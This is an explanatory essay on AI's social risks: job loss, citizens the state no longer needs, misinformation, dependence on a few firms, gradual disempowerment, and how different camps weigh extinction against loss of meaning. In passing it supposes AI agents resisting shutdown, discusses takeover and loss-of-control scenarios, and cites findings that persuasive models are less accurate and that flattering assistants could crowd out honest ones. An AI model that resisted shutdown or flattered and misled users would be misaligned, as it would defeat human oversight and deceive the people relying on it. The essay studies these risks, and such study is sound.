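People have feared mass unemployment from machines for two centuries, and so far new work has replaced the old. The economist James Bessen gives the example of the cash machine, which reduced the number of tellers a bank branch needed. That made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and for many years employed more tellers than before. Automation also creates new occupations. David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

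Something similar could happen in call centres. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that AI lowers the language barrier, making it easier to trade labour between countries. If an American company can hire fluent-sounding agents abroad for less, it may offer more telephone support, and offshore employment could grow even as each call takes less work.

The usual reply is that earlier machines replaced particular human abilities, while AI may eventually replace nearly all of them. When tractors replaced farm workers, people could move to factories and offices because they could do many things that tractors could not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that employment and wages held up in the past because human abilities are this general. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, argues that AI is a general substitute for human labour, so the new jobs may go to machines too.

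Even then, people might find some work. If computing power is scarce, the most profitable choice is to use AI where its advantage is greatest and leave the rest to people. But the price of AI would limit people's wages. If AI can translate a contract for $5, a client who cares only about the translation will not pay a human $50. A general substitute for human labor could therefore destroy workers' bargaining power without making everyone unemployed.

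The reply depends on AI becoming a general substitute for workers soon, and there is no sign of that yet in the employment figures. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades and many people to move into jobs supervising it. They may underestimate the pace, but customers will still want some services from a person, and automating physical work such as plumbing takes more than intelligence.

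The historical record is also less comforting than it sounds, because wages can lag behind output for decades. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain grew 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages grew only 12 percent. A worker who spent his whole life in that period would have seen little of the gain, even if his grandchildren were better off.

### Citizens whom the state does not need

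An essay in Compact extends the argument from employment to politics, arguing that governments have had to listen to their citizens partly because they needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI companies supplied most of the state's revenue and robots did its fighting, officials would have less reason to respect people's rights. The essay compares this to the "resource curse", the theory that oil wealth hinders democracy because a government funded by oil does not have to bargain with taxpayers.

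Amodei similarly argues that democracy depends partly on the economy's need for the population as a whole. He and the Compact essay agree on this even though his reasons for limiting AI are mostly about catastrophe and the essay's are mostly about liberty and the place of human beings in the world.

The comparison with oil supports a weaker conclusion than the essay's. Norway remained a democracy after becoming rich from oil because it already had strong institutions. Political scientists also disagree about whether oil causes dictatorship. Democracies already pay pensions to millions of people who no longer work, largely because those people vote. People who lost their economic value would lose one protection, and that loss would matter most where their other protections are already weak.

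### Shared truth

Voters can use their remaining power well only if they can find out what their government and employers are doing. Synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images, audio and video, makes this harder. Convincing falsehoods become easier to produce, and as people learn that anything might be fake, genuine evidence becomes easier to dismiss.

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit wrongdoers get from dismissing real evidence as fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested it in experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation kept more support than those who stayed silent or apologised when participants had read about the scandal, but the false claim mostly failed when participants had seen a video. The experiments took place before realistic AI video was common,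 so the finding about video may not last.

AI can also mislead people without anyone intending it. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries check about 3,000 answers that AI assistants gave to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, most often with sourcing. Models have improved since, so the figure is a poor guide to today's error rate. A greater problem may be that millions of people now get answers from the same few products, so a mistake in one can reach more readers than a mistake in any newspaper.

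Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss politics with 19 AI models. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A campaign that only wanted votes would have an incentive to use those methods despite the loss of accuracy.

Simon, Altay and Mercier, however, argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI misinformation were overblown. They reasoned that falsehoods were already plentiful and easy to produce, and that most people saw few of them because they had little interest in them. AI can also correct false beliefs. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had believers in conspiracy theories discuss the evidence with a chatbot, their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

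These results show that AI's effect on shared knowledge depends heavily on what its owners and users want it to do, but not that AI has already destroyed that knowledge. The Compact essay adds that AI could identify people who write anonymously, which might make some who know the truth afraid to publish it.

### Dependence on a few firms

Training the most capable models requires so many specialised computers that few companies can afford it. Other businesses, hospitals and government offices build their services on those companies' models. Once they have adapted their software and dismissed the staff who used to do the work, switching suppliers is expensive, so the supplier can raise prices or change the rules with little risk of losing their business.

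The first stage appears to have become very expensive. Roytburg puts America's net imports of the large computers used for AI at an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. The market for renting computing power was already concentrated in 2025, when Amazon, Microsoft and Google had more than 60 percent of it worldwide, by Synergy Research Group's estimate. When part of Amazon's service failed that October, the failure disrupted Snapchat, British banks and the UK tax authority, and few of their users knew that these services depended on Amazon.

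Daco says AI has mainly delivered concentration so far. He points out that a few companies captured the internet's early gains before cheaper software spread productivity and wage growth through the economy. AI may follow the same course, especially if openly available models stay good enough for most purposes, but he sees no guarantee of this.

Breaking up the largest companies would reduce this dependence, though if Neiman is right it would do little for labour's share of income. Regulation could make the dependence worse. The software engineer Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, accuses a handful of companies of using the fear of AI to shut everyone else out of the technology. Costly safety rules can favour firms with large legal departments, but this is a reason to write the rules carefully, perhaps by applying them only to the most capable models.

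Pope Leo's objection to a few people choosing the values of AI is strongest here. If half the country took advice from one company's model, that company could influence an election without publishing anything false, just by choosing which considerations come first in the model's answers.

### Fukuyama's change of view

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that biotechnology could alter the human nature on which equal rights depend. In *How to Save Democracy from Technology* (2021), he and two co-authors compared the big internet platforms' power over political debate to a loaded weapon left on a table. They proposed letting users choose independent companies to filter what they see, so that no platform could control it alone.

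Fukuyama later wrote in *Delegation and Destruction*, a column for the online magazine Persuasion, that learning more about AI's possible future had made him better appreciate its real dangers.

Delegation is an old problem in political science. A minister cannot make every decision, so she relies on officials who know more than she does about their work and may have aims of their own. She can limit the risk by checking what they do and dismissing those who abuse her trust. An AI agent that makes thousands of decisions an hour is much harder to check, and a ministry that has come to rely on it may be unable to stop using it. A person can therefore come to fear losing control of AI by thinking about how institutions work, without first accepting a theory of what goals superintelligent machines would have.

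Fukuyama's expertise is in government, not machine learning, so his change of mind is little evidence about how capable AI will become, but better evidence about whether institutions could cope.

### A side effect or a danger in itself

Many people in the catastrophic-risk camp treat social disruption as secondary because societies can recover from it. Britain eventually gave factory workers the vote, legal unions and shorter hours. No reform could help after extinction. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about what superintelligence would do, a fall in labour's share of income is minor by comparison.

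Others in the camp count disruption as a risk in its own right. When Amodei called for a slowdown, he listed it with loss of control and bioterrorism, and the International AI Safety Report covers the labour market as well as more dramatic dangers. Mass unemployment could ruin millions of lives even if society eventually recovered. Recovery is also less certain than the British example suggests, because factory workers won their reforms partly by striking, and strikes put little pressure on employers who can replace the strikers with software.

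Social disruption could also make a catastrophe more likely. If a company's AI agents began to resist shutdown, the government would need to believe the evidence, the public would need to accept that it was not fake, and someone would need the power to switch off a system that hospitals and banks relied on. So even a person who cared only about extinction would have a reason to protect the press and prevent such dependence.

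## Gradual disempowerment: a harm both camps recognise

Social disruption could make a sudden AI takeover harder to stop. It could also permanently disempower people without a takeover, if they lost a little influence every year and never regained it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that steady progress in AI could cause this even if no system ever tried to seize power.

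People might remain numerous and rich while being disempowered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for calling this disempowerment permanent: people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and they have no realistic way to get it back.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that the economy, culture and states serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. They attribute this partly to people steering these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly to the systems' need for people to do the work, pay the taxes and fight the wars. They think this need matters more than it seems, since nobody has ever seen a society without it.

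"Gradual Disempowerment" uses a cup of coffee as its example from the economy. A customer can buy one because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and she can afford it because someone pays for her work too. If machines did all the work, she would need another way to get a share of what the economy produces.

Cultural ideas spread from person to person, so an idea that badly harmed the communities holding it tended to disappear when those communities failed. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful idea could survive without a healthy human community.

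The Compact essay makes much the same point about states. Kulveit and colleagues add that soldiers and officials can refuse orders, a risk a government with automated police and clerks would not face.

People can lose influence without anyone intending it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose customers to a faster rival, and a government may likewise fear falling behind other states. Students also have less reason to train for work they expect machines to take over, which leaves fewer people able to do that work if humans need to resume it.

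### A state that stops taxing wages

A government that raises most of its money by taxing wages has a financial reason to provide good schools and clinics, because healthy, educated workers earn more and pay more tax. That reason would weaken if AI took over most of the work and taxes on AI companies' profits replaced taxes on wages.

Households now have little income, so the government pays every adult a monthly sum. This is sensible, and people may live better than before. But the government can cut the payments, and the recipients no longer supply anything it needs. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the state has solved an economic problem by making everyone depend on its goodwill.

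The AI companies, now the main taxpayers, want fewer rules. They lobby ministers and run the assistants most people use to follow the news. Voters hear many good arguments for more automation and elect politicians who agree. Those politicians let AI systems draft laws and run the welfare office. A few elections later, a voter who wants to reverse course struggles to find an official who understands these systems or a party that could govern without them.

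Everyone in this country can still vote, and every machine has worked as intended. Kulveit and colleagues would call the result relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have lost influence. In absolute disempowerment, people could not even secure basic necessities, perhaps because AI businesses had outbid them for land and energy.

The argument for the relative kind is stronger. Keeping everyone fed would cost a very rich economy little, so indifference alone would not make people starve. Kulveit and colleagues reply that human flourishing takes substantial resources, which competition could divert to other uses. Whether that happens depends on how fierce the competition is and whether anyone with power still wants to protect people.

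### Sudden and accumulating risks

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh had already questioned the assumption that an existential catastrophe must be sudden. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls a risk decisive if it comes from one abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. A risk is accumulative if many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse it cannot recover from. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage.

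Her illustration is set in 2040. For years AI has spread disinformation, made devices easier to hack, extended surveillance, destroyed jobs and eroded people's rights. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and years of faked media have left them too distrustful to cooperate. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A world without the earlier damage might have repaired the power grids and recovered.

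Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as the Covid-19 pandemic showed. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but it doesn't show that the survivors could never rebuild. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people can lose the means to change society's direction without any collapse.

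Enfeeblement, the decline of human skill and judgement through reliance on AI, is an accumulative risk. One doctor getting worse at spotting growths does not threaten civilisation, but if most engineers, officials and judges got worse at their jobs in the same way, a society might be unable to cope when its AI systems failed, or to overrule them while they worked.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how disempowerment could become irreversible. Institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more to AI. People get less practice and lose their skills, until they can no longer contest the AI's decisions. A society can prevent that last step by paying some people to keep practising a skill, as airlines do when they train pilots to fly by hand.

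E. M. Forster imagined an enfeebled society in his short story "The Machine Stops" (1909). People live alone in underground rooms, where the Machine supplies food, air, music and something like video calls. Vashti knows several thousand people but hates to be touched, and she is reluctant to visit her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the world. When the Machine begins to fail, people complain at first, then get used to spoiled music and stinking bathwater. Nobody can repair the Machine because nobody understands the whole of it any more, and the people who depend on it die when it stops.

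Forster's Machine never rebels. His ending is less bleak than an existential catastrophe, because some people survive on the surface, and Kuno dies believing that humanity has learnt its lesson.

### Why both camps can claim it

The catastrophic-risk camp sees gradual disempowerment as another route to the outcome it already fears. David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, says that humanity could go extinct quickly through a "rogue AI" or more slowly through gradual disempowerment. Krueger (2026) thinks such an outcome could be more likely than not, and wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI. In *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats gradual disempowerment as the default outcome, even if developers align AI with its users.

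Kulveit and colleagues do not present their scenario as "AI loss of control", but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds the two ideas similar. It also sets out Adam Bales's three kinds of disempowerment. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's ability to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. A sudden takeover would involve domination, but a gradual one could involve only the other two.

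Humanists will recognise the losses along the way. Kulveit and colleagues include companionship among the things AI could replace, because a machine can offer more patience and affection than most people can. If a woman's friends stop asking for her advice, they can then ignore her without losing anything, just as a government can ignore a citizen whose taxes it no longer needs.

The two camps still see different harms in gradual disempowerment. If the process stopped halfway, a humanist would mourn the lost work and friendships, while someone concerned only with catastrophe might be relieved. Both can nevertheless support the same precautions, and the Pro-Human AI Declaration has clauses on both enfeeblement and lock-in.

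Kasirzadeh's idea also applies to harms that concern the AI ethics camp. She cites a 2023 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton said that Timnit Gebru's concerns differed from his and were not "existentially serious". If harms can accumulate as Kasirzadeh describes, some of Gebru's concerns could become existentially serious.

### Could people notice and vote to stop it?

A slow change gives people time to object. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that people could study the problem as it developed, with help from AI, and respond much better than anyone could today. It also gives reasons to doubt that everyone would lose power. The machines would still have human owners, who would receive the income, and if AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax them. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control.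 These leaders are few enough that they could probably agree on what to do.

On this view, a small group of people is more likely to end up with nearly all the power. By the essay's guess, if technical alignment were solved, the disempowerment of all humans would be about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The number is only a guess, but the argument is a serious problem for the claim that everybody would lose, though people outside the small group still would.

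In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit replies that people keep moving the problem somewhere else. They say that if workers lose their bargaining power, the state will redistribute income; if the state stops responding to citizens, democratic culture will restrain it; and if culture drifts, the economy or the government will provide a solution. Each answer is reasonable alone, but each relies on an institution that also depends on people less than it used to. Powerful companies and governments will probably build the truthful advisers, and will influence whose interests they serve.

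This is a good reply to anyone who counts on one institution to rescue the others, but it does not show that all of them will fail together. Institutions may weaken at different speeds, and voters could act while they still have some leverage.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud drew a comparison with kings, who once owned everything and held absolute power yet became figureheads. Aristocrats, he said, could see a huge new source of wealth appearing and mostly failed to share in it. So owning a great deal at the start does not guarantee lasting influence. But the English kings lost power violently, with Parliament fighting a civil war and beheading one of them, and their power went to other people.

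*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also tries to make the best case for the view it criticises. In its scenario, AI systems do not seek power but serve people imperfectly. People prefer assistants that flatter them, and companies stop selling the ones that tell unwelcome truths. Those who hand the most control to AI get ahead of their rivals and adopt beliefs that justify doing so, including successionism. Leaders then deny that anything is being lost. The essay describes this story as coherent and more convincing than its author expected, but still not very likely.

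### The August 2026 critique

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, each change reinforces the others and nobody resists. People have often organised against technologies that threatened them. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens today are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

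Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would follow one path. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the country's economy, and the United States regulates AI lightly. He expects outcomes to differ as a result, while Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowerment as global and permanent.

He proposes that a "social singularity", a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of superintelligence, could come before any technological one. If enough people believe superintelligence is coming, they may act strongly enough to delay or prevent it.

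The events of September 2026 partly support him, because people were reacting mostly to systems that did not yet exist. But their reaction did not produce a law.

The Luddites are an awkward example too, as Jedlička partly concedes when he says the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. If resistance, like a strike, works best while employers still need the people resisting, it may have to come early, which supports Kulveit's concern. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that AI surveillance and automated forces could make protest ineffective, and that countries that limit AI could fall behind those that don't.

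Jedlička allows that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before a revolt interrupted it. His critique is therefore strongest against the idea that disempowerment would be smooth, uniform and almost unopposed.

### What would count as evidence that it has begun

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures that track disempowerment more closely than wider use of AI does, since a tool can increase its user's influence. In the economy, researchers could track AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major company decisions it makes and how much it spends without supervision. In culture, they could track how much popular content AI creates and how deep people's relationships with it become. The political measures are the complexity of laws, AI's role in writing and enforcing them, and whether voting still changes what governments do.

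The evidence is ambiguous. Labour's share of American income was falling long before AI, although Kulveit and colleagues describe it as stable at around 60 percent for over a century. The people who gave up AI for two weeks soon saw other people more, so that trial is poor evidence of a permanent loss.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for "situational disempowerment" in how people use language models. It warns that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work reflected human values less well. Important work could then drift away from those values before AI replaced anyone completely. The paper does not treat deferring to AI as harmful in itself. It considers situational disempowerment less permanent and pervasive than the disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe, so a pattern in conversations would be an early warning at most.

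A single refusal to regulate, like the one in September, is weak evidence of gradual disempowerment, because governments ignored popular demands long before AI. Failed attempts to reverse course would be better evidence. For example, a government might vote to return welfare decisions to human officials and find that nobody could still do the job. Or large majorities might support a limit on AI through several elections without the law changing, while governments still followed public opinion on matters that did not affect AI companies. Evidence against the theory would include a country where labour's share of income fell sharply but public services improved and voters could still remove policies they disliked.

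Researchers may also miss the change if they look only once. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control could go undetected until people had given up their authority, and suggests following the same systems over time. Kasirzadeh wants separate bodies to monitor different parts of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks that spread between banks. Long-term studies need to begin while people still do most of the work, or there will be nothing to compare later results with.

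## How each camp decides which harm comes first

Both camps can support precautions against gradual disempowerment, but a government often has the money or the votes for only one measure. If it has to choose between research on controlling superintelligence and a programme to keep teenagers off companion chatbots, it must weigh the risk of human extinction against widespread loneliness.

Both camps care how many people would suffer from a harm, how likely it is, whether it is permanent, when it would happen, what kind of value people would lose, and who would be to blame. But they weigh these questions differently.

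### Six criteria

The catastrophic-risk camp gives great weight to the number of people a harm would affect, because extinction would affect everyone. Humanists rarely base their case on that number, though the harms they fear could also reach billions of people. If a chatbot encourages one boy to hurt himself, they want someone to act before anyone knows how many others it has talked to.

Someone worried about extinction multiplies the size of a harm by its probability, so a 5 percent chance of losing everyone can outrank a smaller harm that is certain. Humanists more often start with harms people can already observe, such as students struggling with fractions once their AI assistant is gone. They have better evidence that these harms exist, but experiments so far have mostly found small effects.

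The catastrophic-risk camp often ranks harms by whether they would be permanent. Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that a disaster would not count as existential if humanity eventually recovered, even if that took many thousands of years. Permanence is also why Häggström wants to halt the race to superintelligence soon. Nobody can identify the last safe moment, so people will stop either too early or too late, and he would much rather they stopped too early.

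Humanists tend to count a harm as permanent if it cannot be undone within one person's life. A girl who spends her teenage years with a chatbot instead of friends cannot get those years back, even if her country bans such chatbots when she is thirty.

Timing separated the camps more clearly when most people thought superintelligence was generations away. Many in the catastrophic-risk camp now expect it within a few years, so they can also claim to be protecting people alive today. Humanists still have a stronger basis for that claim, because some of the harms they warn about have already begun.

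The camps also disagree about which kind of value matters most. Krueger calls preventing extinction an overriding priority because all other efforts would be meaningless if humanity died out. Humanists put more weight on the things that make survival worthwhile. Krueger is right that people must survive to have anything else. But people also need food to have friendships, and a family with a full cupboard doesn't spend every spare hour buying more. Whether to spend the next pound or hour on survival depends on how much it would reduce the risk of extinction.

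Blame matters less when the harm is extinction, since an accident could kill everyone just as a crime could. It matters more to humanists, who think a company wrongs a lonely boy by designing a chatbot to keep him talking, but that a long winter that keeps him indoors does not wrong him. The AI ethics camp cares about blame even more. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, write that they take both present and long-term risks seriously but want the debate to centre on accountability instead of "longtermist abstractions".

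### Expected value and future generations

The usual way to combine the size of a harm with its probability is expected value. To calculate it, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, supposes that a company's new model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people:

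0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths

Häggström takes this number of deaths from one product seriously but does not let it settle the question, because multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss is a dubious procedure that could justify almost anything. Blaise Pascal used similar reasoning to argue that people should bet on God, since even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any earthly loss.

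The total grows much larger if it includes people not yet born. Nick Bostrom estimated, on what he considered conservative assumptions, that 10^16 people could still live on Earth. With that number in place of 8 billion, Häggström's one-in-a-million risk means an expected loss of 10 billion lives. Philosophers who give the far future this much weight are called longtermists. Bostrom also proposed a rule of thumb, "maxipok", for anyone trying to do good impartially: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

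These enormous totals depend on humanity becoming safer later. Suppose that every century carries a 20 percent risk of extinction. Humanity can then expect to survive four more centuries on average (0.8 / 0.2). Removing this century's risk completely would raise the average to five (1 / 0.2), a gain of only one century, because the later risks would remain. A longtermist can reply, perhaps rightly, that this is an unusually dangerous period and that the risk will fall once humanity gets through it.

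The philosopher Toby Ord argues for preventing extinction partly for the sake of people who might live later. In *The Precipice* (2020) he also argues that each generation inherits its knowledge and institutions from earlier ones, and so has reason to pass them on. A conservative humanist could easily accept this second argument, because it does not depend on how many people might live later.

Shulman and Thornley, who are sympathetic to longtermism, think the argument from future generations demands too much for a democratic government to adopt it. If the loss of all future people matters overwhelmingly, a government should impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that. Shulman and Thornley also think the argument is unnecessary. From published estimates, they calculate that the average American has about a 1 percent chance of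 dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster in the next decade, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would therefore justify spending much more on prevention even if future generations did not matter.

Häggström has come to a similar view. He still thinks longtermism has a lot of merit, but calls it an "impractical detour" because there is little need to discuss people a million years from now if AI might kill everyone by 2030.

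### Counting only the people alive today

Leaving out future people can have a surprising effect, however. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would be best for people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, would raise life expectancy if

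(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same calculation would give a limit of 33 percent (1 − 40/60). Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient considering risky surgery, who will die soon without it. When he allows for safety research that makes the launch less dangerous over time, the best choice is usually to wait, but in most cases for less than ten years.

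Bostrom's earlier work counted future generations and showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk. His advice changed because he counted the interests of different people, while his view of how dangerous AI is stayed the same.

A 97 percent risk of death looks acceptable here only because the calculation gives the thirteenth century of someone's life as much weight as the first. Bostrom's more elaborate models relax this assumption, and he does not recommend that anyone launch at such odds. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* still leaves out most of what people care about. Many people want humanity to continue after their own deaths, and he doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of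 Bostrom's paper defends the focus on existing people as one part of a more complex moral view, not a final verdict. This is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but it does not settle what policy should be.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, Policy A cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which saves 83 million lives in expectation with 8.3 billion people alive. Policy B is certain to spare one billion people a lasting loss of meaning. It does as much good as Policy A if that loss would have taken away 8.3 percent of the value of each person's life.

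Now suppose that another 100 billion people will live if humanity survives. The comparison depends on where they count.

| Who counts | Expected lives A saves | People B protects | Loss per person at which B matches A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now | 83 million | 1 billion | 8.3% of a life's value |
| Future people too, but only for A | 1.083 billion | 1 billion | None: even 100% is too little |
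| Future people too, for both policies | 1.083 billion | 108.3 billion | 1% |
| Future people too, but only for B | 83 million | 108.3 billion | About 0.08% |

If future people count only toward A's benefits, B cannot match it, even by rescuing a billion people from lives with no value. But if the loss of meaning would also affect everyone, present and future, losing just 1 percent of the value of each life would be as bad as the extinction risk that A removes.

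The last row follows from a common moral view that someone who is never born loses nothing, but people who will be born should have good lives. On this view, extinction harms only the people it kills, while a permanent loss of meaning harms every later generation.

A harm's permanence and scope affect its rank as much as whether it kills anyone. A humanist could accept the longtermists' arithmetic and still rank the loss of meaning first if she could show that AI would permanently damage nearly everyone's life, but nobody has shown this yet. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* makes a related argument from the longtermists' side. It rejects maxipok, the principle that preventing existential catastrophe should come first, because many other ways of improving the far future rival such prevention in expected value.

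The 8.3 percent would be the hardest number to estimate in practice. Health economists sometimes ask patients how many years of life they would give up to be cured of an illness. By that method, someone who would choose 73 years with work and friends she values over 80 years without them puts the loss at a little over 8 percent. But a person who has lived with the loss since childhood might not notice it, a problem that Nozick's experience machine also raises.

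### Why many humanists refuse to do the sum

Many humanists think it is wrong to compare these harms by number at all, so they would not try to find a better number. Immanuel Kant distinguished price from dignity. If something has a price, an equivalent can replace it, as one banknote can replace another. A person has dignity and therefore no equivalent, so nobody can make up for destroying her by producing enough of something else.

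In remarks prepared for a Cambridge Union debate, the philosopher Alice Crary (2025) also argues that we must not "treat human life as a numbers game". She makes the point political by associating such calculations with rich people who are helping to cause the disasters they are preparing to survive. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a critique of a book by the longtermist William MacAskill, likewise objects to reducing people, animals and nature to calculations about maximising value.

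Other philosophers have made the objection more precise by questioning whether small harms to many people add up to one large harm. Moreno (2022) explains in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?* that longtermism assumes they do, and that John Taurek challenged this assumption in 1977 in "Should the Numbers Count?". Curran (2025) illustrates the challenge in *Longtermism and aggregation* with a driverless train heading for an unconscious man. A bystander can stop the train, but this will make all the passengers late. Most people think she must stop it, however many passengers there are. No single passenger suffers the sum of all the delays, so none of them has a complaint as serious as the man's.

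Curran then imagines a philanthropist called Arthur who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI safety research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a disaster that kills all 100 million people in a country. In expectation, it saves 50 lives, five times as many as the treatment. But it lowers each citizen's risk of death by only one in two million, while each patient is nearly certain to die without help.

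Arthur might reply that he should think about the 50 people he would save, whoever they turn out to be. Curran answers that there are no such people, because either the disaster happens and 100 million die, or it doesn't and nobody does. Arthur is almost certain that the research will make no difference to anyone, so he cannot tell the patients that he let them die to save 50 others. If the citizens' risks were independent, he really could expect to save about 50, and Curran thinks his justification would be much better.

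Curran also considers whether the citizens' tiny claims could add up to outweigh the patients' claims. Her test is whether a person may refuse to bear the smaller harm when bearing it would spare someone else the larger one. If Harry sees a child choking across a road, he should cross to help her, despite a very small chance that a car will kill him. His tiny risk does not excuse him, so Curran concludes that tiny risks to many people cannot outweigh near-certain death for a few.

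This argument is weaker against Policy A, which reduces everyone's chance of dying by one in a hundred. Most of us would admire Harry for running a risk that large, but we probably wouldn't say he had to run it. Curran could answer that real policies seldom change the distant future so predictably. But existing estimates of AI risk are high enough that some safety measures might lower it by more than a tiny amount.

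Refusing to add up harms does not always favour the humanists either. If we compare only individual claims, Policy B is the better choice in the first version of the invented example, because losing 8.3 percent of a life is worse for each person than a 1 percent risk of losing all of it. But on the same principle, saving one person from certain death should come before sparing any number of people a few more lonely evenings each with a chatbot.

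*Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons* directs the objection at people who refuse to add up harms, arguing that they fail to want each person's good separately. When a second person is in danger, there is a second life to care about, so two deaths should matter more than one. This is persuasive when the harms are equally serious, but less so when a huge number of trivial harms would outweigh a death. Karri Heikkinen thinks strong longtermism conflicts so deeply with views that limit adding up harms that longtermists would do better to argue against those views than to accommodate them.

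Dignity is probably more useful as a limit on what people may do to each other than as a way of ranking harms. It explains why a company should not gamble with everyone's lives just because the average result looks good. It helps less when an official must choose between funding AI safety research and funding youth clubs, since neither choice uses anyone merely as a means.

### An obedient superintelligence that does all the work

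If a machine takeover were the only danger, the catastrophic-risk camp would have no reason to fear a superintelligence that people could always correct and switch off, even if it did every job better than they could. Krueger and others who worry about gradual disempowerment would still ask who gives the machine its orders, and whether people could keep their influence once nobody needed them. Bostrom thinks life in such a world could be very good.

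Humanists would see a serious loss, because most people would no longer be needed for what they can do, but they would disagree about how serious it was. The Catholic Church has long taught that work is part of human dignity as well as a way to earn money, so a generous income would not make up for losing it. A secular humanist who judges AI mainly by its contribution to human happiness might accept this world if people turned out to be happy in it. Häggström suspects that most readers of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* will react to its scenarios with something like "yuck", so people far outside the humanist camp may share its unease.

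### Work and friendship at a 10 percent risk

A hypothetical country protects human jobs, schools and friendships by law, but lets a few laboratories build a superintelligence with a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone on Earth. Among people alive today, the expected death toll is 830 million. Most of the catastrophic-risk camp would put stopping the laboratories ahead of everything else.

The camp has no agreed limit, however, on how much extinction risk to accept in return for AI's benefits. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this limit a person's "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2 percent. Häggström does not name a figure, but he warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them (0.98^35 ≈ 0.49). In Bostrom's model, which counts existing people, a 10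 percent risk could be well worth taking if success brought much longer lives, but not if it brought no benefit.

Humanists have a strong reason to put extinction first here, since the country has already protected what they value most and could lose all of it. Those who accept ageing and death as part of being human will also be less tempted by the prize of 1,400 years. Another humanist, whose mother has Alzheimer's disease, might tolerate some risk for a cure. Others may doubt the 10 percent figure.

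Respecting dignity cannot mean avoiding all risk, because even crossing a street could conceivably set off a chain of events that ends in catastrophe. Requiring consent is more workable. Häggström points out that a taxi driver who wanted to jump a drawbridge as it opened would at least ask his passengers. He accepts that giving everyone on Earth a veto would block almost any large project, so he asks for the support of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. A humanist could adopt the same rule without calculating anything, though it would expose the outvoted minority to a risk they had refused.

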